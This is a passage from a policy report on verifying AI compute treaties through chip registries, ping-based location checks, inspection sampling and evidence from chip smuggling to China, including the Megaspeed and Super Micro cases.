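where H is again a hash function, ∘ again joins the items, and r is a long random number. Without r, a rival could hash every plausible combination of chip, owner and location until one matched. A check could then work as follows:

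1. The verifier picks a serial number at random from the chipmakers' lists.
2. Each country states whether that chip is in its registry.
3. The country that claims the chip reveals its entry and r. The verifier confirms that they produce the published hash, and then checks the chip itself.
4. If no country claims the chip, it is missing.

After 1,600 checks, the verifier would have seen fewer than one in 10,000 of the world's entries. The rest would stay secret, and no country could change them without being detected.

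This protects the identity of owners and the location of their chips, but it doesn't hide how many chips a country has. If 20% of the chips in a random sample of 1,600 are in one country, that country probably has between 18% and 22% of the world's chips. A government that wants to keep its total secret would therefore object to the sampling. But outsiders can already estimate national totals roughly, so governments may accept this disclosure. Nuclear inspectors have handled a similar conflict with "information barriers", which Sastry and colleagues describe as a way to confirm that a warhead is what its owner claims without revealing anything else about it.

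### Cost, surveillance and trade secrets

A database with tens of millions of entries is cheap by government standards, but checking the entries is expensive. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would cover its existing work. Convergence Analysis noted that a president could order BIS to start a registry but could not normally give it more money without Congress. A small fee on each chip could pay for many inspectors, since $450 million is less than 0.4% of the $126 billion that Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA has earned from its Hopper chips alone.

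The objection about surveillance is more serious. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a registry, and think governments should answer this before building one. A partial reply is that the chips in question cost tens of thousands of dollars and mostly belong to data center operators. Governments also track many other large transactions, such as cash payments of more than $10,000, which American businesses have to report.

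Exempting individuals and small buyers would protect most people's privacy, but smugglers could exploit the exemption. If purchases of up to eight chips were exempt, 400 people could buy 3,200 H100s and pass them all to one company, which could then do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The registry could still record each small sale with an order number but without the buyer's name, so that investigators could trace the chips if they later turned up in a large data center.

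Companies worry that competitors could learn their plans from the number of chips they buy. This is a strong argument against a public registry, but a weaker one against a registry that only inspectors can read, especially if the entries are hashed. Supporters of a public registry reply that hidden chips would be harder to explain away, because researchers and journalists could compare the entries with what they see. Publishing totals for each country while keeping the owners confidential would probably satisfy more people than making the registry fully public or fully confidential.

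Anyone who opposes restrictions on computing, such as a limit on how much one company may have, also has a good political reason to oppose a registry, whatever its technical design. Convergence Analysis expected a registry to do little harm to innovation because it restricts nothing by itself, but acknowledged that it would make later restrictions easier.

### Chips that were never listed

The random sample of 1,600 chips works because the hidden chips are on the list, so someone may eventually ask to see them. Nobody will ask to see a chip that was never listed. Passing every check would therefore show that the listed chips are where they should be, but not whether others exist.

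A factory could leave some of its chips out of the registry. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after untraceable homemade "ghost guns". They think this is unlikely, because advanced chips are so hard to make that a secret factory could not get near the state of the art. Inspectors could also install monitoring equipment on a known factory's machines or look for undeclared purchases of materials. This reasoning is convincing for a secret factory, but less so for a large, well-known one in a country that refuses to join the registry.

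Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will remain effective even as training thresholds fall, unlike searching for hidden data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that training across many small sites is less efficient than using one large cluster and therefore needs more chips, which makes it harder to do without using registered ones. But the paper also warns that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so a developer could declare a run just under the limit and use old, unregistered chips to push it over.

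Chips sold before a registry exists are the largest gap in its coverage. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, when there was no registry to record them. If the world's stock kept doubling every year, these chips would make up only an eighth of it by the end of 2028, but most of them could still be running.

A new registry would therefore have to begin with owners declaring the chips they already have. Old sales records would help to check the declarations of companies that bought directly from the chipmakers. They would help much less with a chip that has passed through a distributor and two resellers, because its owner could leave it out with little risk of anyone tracing it.

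## Checking that registered chips are where the record says

A registry gives a location for every chip, but the verifier must still check that the chip is there. Most research on this concerns US export controls, where officials want to know whether a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia has ended up in China. Confirming the country is often enough for that purpose. A verifier of AI training may need to confirm the building, since a company could move its chips to an undeclared site in the same city.

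### Comparing the methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods of locating chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings. The team's four criteria were, roughly, that an outsider can confirm the result (verifiable), the location is precise enough to be useful (accurate), the method is hard to fool (secure), and the verifier can run the check again later (repeatable).

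CSET looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation. The ways to cheat listed in the table are examples, and the last column gives CSET's verdict.

| Method | How it works | A way to cheat | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Bring the chips back just before the visit | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Send them from an undeclared site | No |
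| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Film a different site | No |
| Inventory software | A program on the owner's servers reports which chips it finds | Alter the reports | No |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A receiver works out its position from satellite signals | Broadcast fake signals | No |
| Network topology | The verifier infers the location from the networks a chip connects to | Route the connection through another country | No |
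| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time how long the chip takes to reply | Copy the chip's key | Yes |

All five methods that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what physical inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

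The ten million scenarios all share the same basic model, so a mistake in the model could affect every one of them. Chips found per dollar is also a better measure for an export control agency on a small budget than for a treaty. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing. Pings find 600 of them for $1 million, and inspections find 950 for $50 million. Pings find more chips per dollar, but they leave 400 missing instead of 50. Feldgoise thinks that preventing all smuggling is impossible and that enforcement should aim to disrupt large smuggling rings, but a treaty partner would want to know how many chips were still missing.

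### How a ping works

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A check could go like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which should match the chip's entry in the registry.
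4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. It repeats the check several times and uses the fastest reply, because network congestion can only add delay.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10 ms round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometers, nearly the area of India. Checks from several servers narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside all of their circles.

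An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make the chip look closer. This is useful for export controls. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 ms to reply to a server in Singapore over fiber. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore replies in 5 ms, it is not in Hainan.

The same limit applies to relays, in which someone passes a registry's request on to a chip in another country. The chip's signature would be valid, but the detour would take extra time, which a nearby landmark could measure.

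These calculations are imprecise. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cheat with a chain of radio links could answer within 10 ms from as far as 1,500 km away. Signing also takes time, and if it takes 5 ms, an honest chip looks up to 500 km farther away than it is. The verifier could subtract those 5 ms, but then someone who had copied the key to a faster computer could sign in 1 ms and use the other 4 ms to answer from 400 km farther away.

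CSET estimates that locating a chip by ping is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fiber covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. A ping therefore cannot reliably tell two nearby data centers apart. A company could move 3,200 H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, to a warehouse 10 km away, and the chips' replies would look the same as before.

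Pings are cheap, however. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 33 H100s, to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the method needs only a firmware update, so it could also cover chips already in use if their owners install the update.

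### Silent chips and copied keys

A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't answer, so the verifier can't tell where it is. Most silent chips will probably be silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs, storage or being in a data center kept offline for security. If 1% of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents were silent on a given day, a few thousand stolen chips would not stand out among the 220,000.

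The verifier could set a deadline for chips to check in and send an inspector to any chip that misses it. But with a 90-day deadline, 3,200 unresponsive H100s could do 10^25 FLOP before an inspection. A shorter deadline would mean more visits to honest owners. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, suggests on-site audits instead for data centers that are always offline.

A copied key is a worse problem than a chip that doesn't answer pings, because the verifier sees nothing unusual. Someone with physical access to a chip could extract its private key and put it on an ordinary computer at the registered address. That computer would answer every ping on time with a valid signature while the chip was used somewhere else. Because every NVIDIA chip has its own key, hiding a large cluster would require extracting thousands of keys. This could be slow and expensive, but a government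 might consider it worthwhile.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, ICML 2026 workshop) proposes identifying GPUs by the physical characteristics of their hardware instead of by a stored key. In small-scale tests, a proof of concept recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

Small tests can't show how rare false matches are. Suppose the fingerprints of two different chips match once in 10,000 comparisons. Fifty GPUs make only 1,225 pairs, so a test of fifty would probably find no false matches. But a cheat with 10,000 other chips could expect to have one that passes for the missing chip. The fingerprint would also have to stay recognizable as a chip ages and heats up, and be impossible for a computer to imitate using recorded measurements.

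Pings also don't show what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong objection to relying on location alone, but a verifier that knows where the chips are at least knows which data center operators to ask about the chips' work.

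### How many chips to inspect

A server can ping every chip every day, but inspectors can visit only some of them. If a fraction f of the listed chips are missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them follows the same formula as for re-running random training segments:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of registered chips are missing from their recorded locations, about 300 random checks will find at least one missing chip with 95% probability. If 0.1% are missing, it takes about 3,000 checks. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ f checks, where f is the fraction of chips missing.

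The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of chips missing and hardly at all on the length of the list. But a treaty threshold corresponds to a fixed number of chips, which is a smaller fraction of a longer list and so takes more checks to detect. The next table treats the world's stock as 22 million H100s, all registered.

| Missing H100s | What they could do in 90 days | Share of the list | Checks for 95% confidence |
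|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 0.15% | 2,100 |
| 3,200 | 10^25 FLOP | 0.015% | 21,000 |
| 320 | 10^24 FLOP | 0.0015% | 210,000 |

A few thousand checks are realistic, but 210,000 would be a huge undertaking. For the lower thresholds, inspectors would need other evidence, such as missed pings, to decide where to look.

Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the whole list, which means a lot of traveling. Suppose a company lists its chips at 500 sites of equal size, but five of the sites are empty, so 1% of the chips are missing. Checking 300 chips at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a missing one, but they would have to visit about 225 sites. If they saved time by picking five sites at random and checking 60 chips at each, they would still check 300 chips, but they would have only about a 5% chance of visiting an empty site.

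Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. With enough notice, an owner could also bring missing chips back for the inspection.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognize every substitute for a missing chip. If they recognize only a fraction d of substitutes, the chance of catching the cheat is 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With 1% of the chips missing and inspectors recognizing one substitute in ten, 95% confidence takes about 3,000 checks instead of 300. If inspectors never recognize substitutes, no number of checks is enough. Smugglers have allegedly shown inspectors hardware with false identities, so a chip's identity has to be hard to copy.

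Even perfect inspections would reveal nothing about chips that were never registered, because f counts only the chips on the list.

### NVIDIA's monitoring software

NVIDIA already has software that can do part of this check. Its fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program that customers install on their servers. According to NVIDIA, the program reports data such as each GPU's temperature, power use and errors, and customers can see their GPUs grouped by location. The program's code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

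The service can also estimate which country a GPU is in. It does this by measuring the delay in communication with NVIDIA's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The service's attestation doesn't cover the roughly 4 million Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA had sold by October 2025, so for those it has to rely on reports that a dishonest owner could alter more easily.

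On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been entirely optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the software if that helped get shipments approved.

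NVIDIA had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 2% of them. The new requirement should raise that share, but Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which GPUs it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

Even full coverage might not satisfy a rival government. NVIDIA runs the servers that collect the replies, and the US government can audit the results. China would have little reason to trust them, just as the US would have little reason to trust a similar service from Huawei. For a treaty, each side would probably want its own landmarks, or landmarks that both sides had inspected.

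### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

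The bill does not insist on pings. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three options and leaves room for others:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certification by a company with headquarters in the US that it still has all the chips, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server

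The choice among these options makes a big difference because a company can easily prepare for an audit with plenty of notice, and a certificate depends on the company's honesty. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" for this reason and also finds the deadlines far too long. The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further methods, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the bill.

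The chip industry's main lobby group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It has also argued that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven" features into law could damage trust in American chips, as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports. Other companies, including GeoComply, signed a letter supporting the bill. GeoComply works on location verification and could gain business from the law.

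NVIDIA belongs to the association but may have been more positive in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had said the company could implement the measures. Their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection. His account is plausible, though, since NVIDIA had announced almost a year earlier that it had software that could estimate which country a GPU was in. Locating cooperative customers' chips is also much easier than catching a government that extracts keys.

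The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, without revealing its data or computations, and that chip operators already collect more sensitive information, such as power consumption. This answers the worry about surveillance better than the one about hacking, since even new code that collects very little can contain mistakes.

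The bill would cover only some of the chips that a treaty verifier needs to check. It applies to exports, so it would exclude the many chips that stay in the United States and the AI chips that Huawei makes and sells within China.

Congress has not yet passed it. In July 2026, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the Senate would add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved including it and two other chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the defense bill's text could appear within days. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text accepts inventory software alone,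 exporters could comply with a method that CSET judged too insecure.

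## What chip smuggling shows about missing chips

Smuggling to China is the best available measure of how many AI chips escape tracking. The United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smugglers have a strong reason to hide where these chips go, as officials and journalists do to look for them. A verifier trying to count every chip would face much the same task as those officials, though with better tools.

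### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, making up roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval for the number smuggled is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American AI company xAI had about as much computing power at the time as the estimated total smuggled. Epoch AI combined two models to get these figures, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one of chips on sale in China.

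The diversion model starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, found in indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the allegations may be wrong, and a lot of smuggling never comes to light, so the model adjusts for both:

chips smuggled = chips in allegations × share of allegations that hold up ÷ detection rate

A rough version, using the middle of each range, shows how this works. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro chips went to China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints reduces the total to about 191,000. A further discount of 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, which gives

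153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation, which repeatedly picks random values from each range, has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI based the rate partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. In the rough version above, a rate of 80% means about 190,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, 60% means 255,000 and 10% means 1.5 million. The discrepancy affects the low end of the estimate but hardly changes the middle, because the two medians are 25% and 24.5%.

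Even a correct detection rate would overstate the share of chips that a treaty verifier would find if it had only 90 days. The rate includes chips that investigators learned about long after they were smuggled, since catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

The resale model estimates smuggling by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, and for most of the period it assumes that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. At those rates, 75 sellers would move between 15,000 and 900,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, because it thinks only about 82% of the chips pass through sellers that journalists could find. The model's median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

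To combine the models, Epoch AI averaged random results from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. Both models occasionally produce very high results, which pull the average up, so the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale model's figure even though that model has less weight.

Averaging the two models also narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges. That would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated, but both use several of the same cases. The resale model also uses a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips, some of which may have been in the servers from the Super Micro case. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the combined interval.

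### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

Two earlier estimates were lower but in the same range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also included 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | Range for the total |
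|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Not covered | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's yearly figures don't add up to its total because each one is a separate median.)

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on CNAS's work, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. For 2024, ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure and counted every chip as an H100, although some were probably older, slower A100s. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to CNAS's. Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and for how much each one sells. If CNAS had overestimated the number of sellers,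 all three estimates would probably be too high.

One news story can also change the estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro allegations became public. Discovering another scheme of that size could have a similar effect.

ChinaTalk has one more independent check, but it reveals little about smuggling. Two of its writers separately estimated all the computing power available to China, one by adding up chips and the other from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. They compared results only at the end, and both had reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips are only 16% of that, so if smuggling were twice as large, the total would be about 3.3 million, well inside ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

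The largest part of the 2.8 million is a little over 1 million H100-equivalents in other countries that Chinese companies can use remotely. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips. None of the chips abroad had to enter China, so they could all be where a registry listed them.

### The gap in Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of NVIDIA hardware. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025. NVIDIA had cataloged servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

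Epoch AI converts the difference of 50,000 GPUs, mostly Blackwells, to 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The difference does not prove that any of the GPUs went to China. Some could have been in warehouses that NVIDIA had not yet checked, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports.

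NVIDIA's explanations have not closed the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes what Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal found:

- In mid-November 2025, NVIDIA told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.
- In December, it said it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found.
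- NVIDIA told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and NVIDIA declined to comment on this.
- NVIDIA also gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through NVIDIA's hardware partners. Bloomberg found that it was 50,000 too low.

The last gap is the same size as the gap between imports and inventory, but it concerns how many chips Megaspeed bought rather than where they are. If the world's largest AI chipmaker can miscount one customer's purchases by 50,000 chips, a verifier can't assume that a chipmaker's sales records are complete, at least for chips that go through server makers.

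A ban by the chipmaker didn't stop chips from reaching a buyer either. In May 2025, US investigators asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. NVIDIA says it stopped selling and shipping to Megaspeed in June, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. But Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arriving for Megaspeed that November. They equal about 44,000 H100s, enough for more than 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If NVIDIA's account is right, the chips either left NVIDIA before the ban or came from another seller.

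In November 2026, Bloomberg reported finding a rack of restricted GB300s in Shanghai, at a site with links to a former Megaspeed executive. Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte (Stan 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). A Chinese company, Shuoyao, had pledged the rack as security for a loan, and describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The case shows that investigators can sometimes trace hardware to its maker once they find it, though it does not explain the 50,000 missing GPUs.

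### What NVIDIA now accepts

NVIDIA long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR, this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling.

Huang maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). Senators from both parties were skeptical. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen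 Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Whatever the truth about NVIDIA's conduct, some of the testimony concerns how well it could track its chips after a sale. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. NVIDIA later found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Huang also said NVIDIA was learning about companies Megaspeed may have worked with "through media reports, just as you are". So NVIDIA had neither a guaranteed right to inspect chips after a sale nor a reliable way to find out who had them.

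### The Super Micro indictment

In the Super Micro case, the largest so far, US prosecutors allege that company employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with NVIDIA chips to a front company that was sending them to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

The only shipments to China for which the indictment explicitly alleges a value are $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers, and that "most" of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. When it published its estimate in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in its database in court.

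At Epoch AI's conversion rate, $510 million worth of servers is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If the allegation is true, two months of shipments delivered nearly enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. The Commerce Department put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company, but the indictment didn't make the allegations public until much later. A verifier that relied on criminal cases would find out about the smuggling long after such a run had finished.

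These servers had a legitimate buyer on paper, so a registry that recorded only the first sale would have listed the front company as the owner and flagged nothing. If prosecutors are right, the company was buying far more servers than it could have housed, which should have looked suspicious. A registry could check for this by comparing each owner's purchases with the electricity and space available at its sites.

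### Comparing two countries' trade records

When one country exports goods to another, both usually record the shipment, so their figures should roughly match. Economists call these paired figures mirror data. A large mismatch can reveal smuggling even when nobody has caught the smugglers.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the figures for servers. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is

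$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

Smugglers have a reason to disguise a shipment leaving Malaysia, but much less reason to disguise it on arrival in China, where selling these chips is legal. This would explain why the servers appear in China's import figures but not in Malaysia's export figures. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips, which had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If that shipment had gone through, Malaysia's export figures for servers would have been $12.2 million too low.

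Mismatches can also have innocent causes. Import values often include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't, but this normally makes a difference of a few percent and cannot account for a sixfold gap. Shipping routes could explain more of the gap. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and ships it through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Epoch AI, where Juniewicz works, says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

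If the whole $3.2 billion was for smuggled AI servers, at the same price per H100-equivalent as in the Super Micro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median, through Malaysia alone. Smuggled chips often sell for more, in which case the money would have bought fewer. Some of these chips could also be in the Megaspeed or Super Micro allegations, so a verifier should not add them to the other totals. But the estimate doesn't depend on how many sellers journalists found or on an assumed detection rate, so it is better evidence of large-scale smuggling than the agreement among the three models.

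Mirror data work only if at least one country records the shipment correctly. This is a serious limitation for a treaty, because a government that wanted to build a hidden stock of chips could leave them out of its own import figures.

### Why documented cases add up to so little

The nonprofit research group C4ADS looked for individual transactions instead of estimating a total (Kondi 2026, *Covert Compute*). It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

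Together these come to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in the Super Micro allegations. This total is a minimum, because C4ADS searched only six months of Chinese government records and counted only chips that a document mentioned by name. Kondi writes that the findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips. The findings do establish that restricted chips continued to reach Chinese buyers through several countries.

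C4ADS also examined who owns Megaspeed and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Establishing even these possible ties required a specialist investigation.

### How far the losses apply to a treaty

Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips has been smuggled, with a 90% interval of about 1.3% to 7%. But most AI chips stay in the United States, where using them requires no smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72%. The other 28% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents is about 6 million, so smugglers may have diverted roughly a tenth of the computing power that went to the rest of the world.

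Together, 660,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, four times as much as the largest training runs known in late 2025. But these chips are spread among many different buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. ChinaTalk also questions how well smuggled chips would work in large clusters, because NVIDIA would not service them. Some orders were much larger, though. One broker arranged 2,400 H100s for a single customer. Those chips could do about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

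These losses may well exaggerate those a treaty would face, because they happened without a chip registry or routine location checks, and the agency responsible had little money. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, compared with the $55 million a year the agency had for export enforcement. CNAS's recommendations include notifying the government whenever a controlled chip changes hands and using software to check that the chip is not in China.

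Those measures would probably have made the largest alleged schemes much harder. If Megaspeed had registered its 136,000 GPUs, a daily check would have shown within days which ones were not responding. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case should also have failed a signature check. The current loss rate is therefore a poor predictor of the rate under a well-run registry, though nobody has tried one and measured how much lower the rate would be.

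One-time inspections would help less. The order for 2,400 H100s was so large that NVIDIA sent staff to the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI lists all of the chips as diverted.

A treaty would also have to deal with cheats more capable than these smugglers, who were mostly private businesses trying to make money, many of them careless enough for journalists to find. A government could pay to have keys extracted from chips, control its own customs records and keep inspectors out of certain buildings. Better checks would reduce the number of missing chips, but a more determined opponent could increase it again.

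Many of the chips already missing are probably running in ordinary Chinese data centers, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. Their owners might object, because investigators could use each chip's identity to trace the companies that supplied it. An amnesty for past smuggling would make honest declarations more likely and the count more complete, but the United States would have to give up some prosecutions.

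## Old GPUs and other chips that cannot attest

Even a complete list of the world's AI chips would include many that cannot sign a report about their work. Newer chips can attest, and the old ones make up a smaller share of the total every year. That falling share is not a good reason to wait for the old chips to wear out, because it does not mean that they can do less computing.

### Which chips cannot attest

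NVIDIA's data center chips could not reliably attest before the Hopper generation. NVIDIA describes the H100, a Hopper chip, as the first GPU to support confidential computing. Earlier generations had some of the necessary parts. The V100 and its successors check their firmware for tampering, and the next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper added measured boot and a root of trust on the chip itself, which together produce evidence that an outsider can check. An A100, the main Ampere chip, can reject bad firmware but cannot dependably prove to anyone else that it did.

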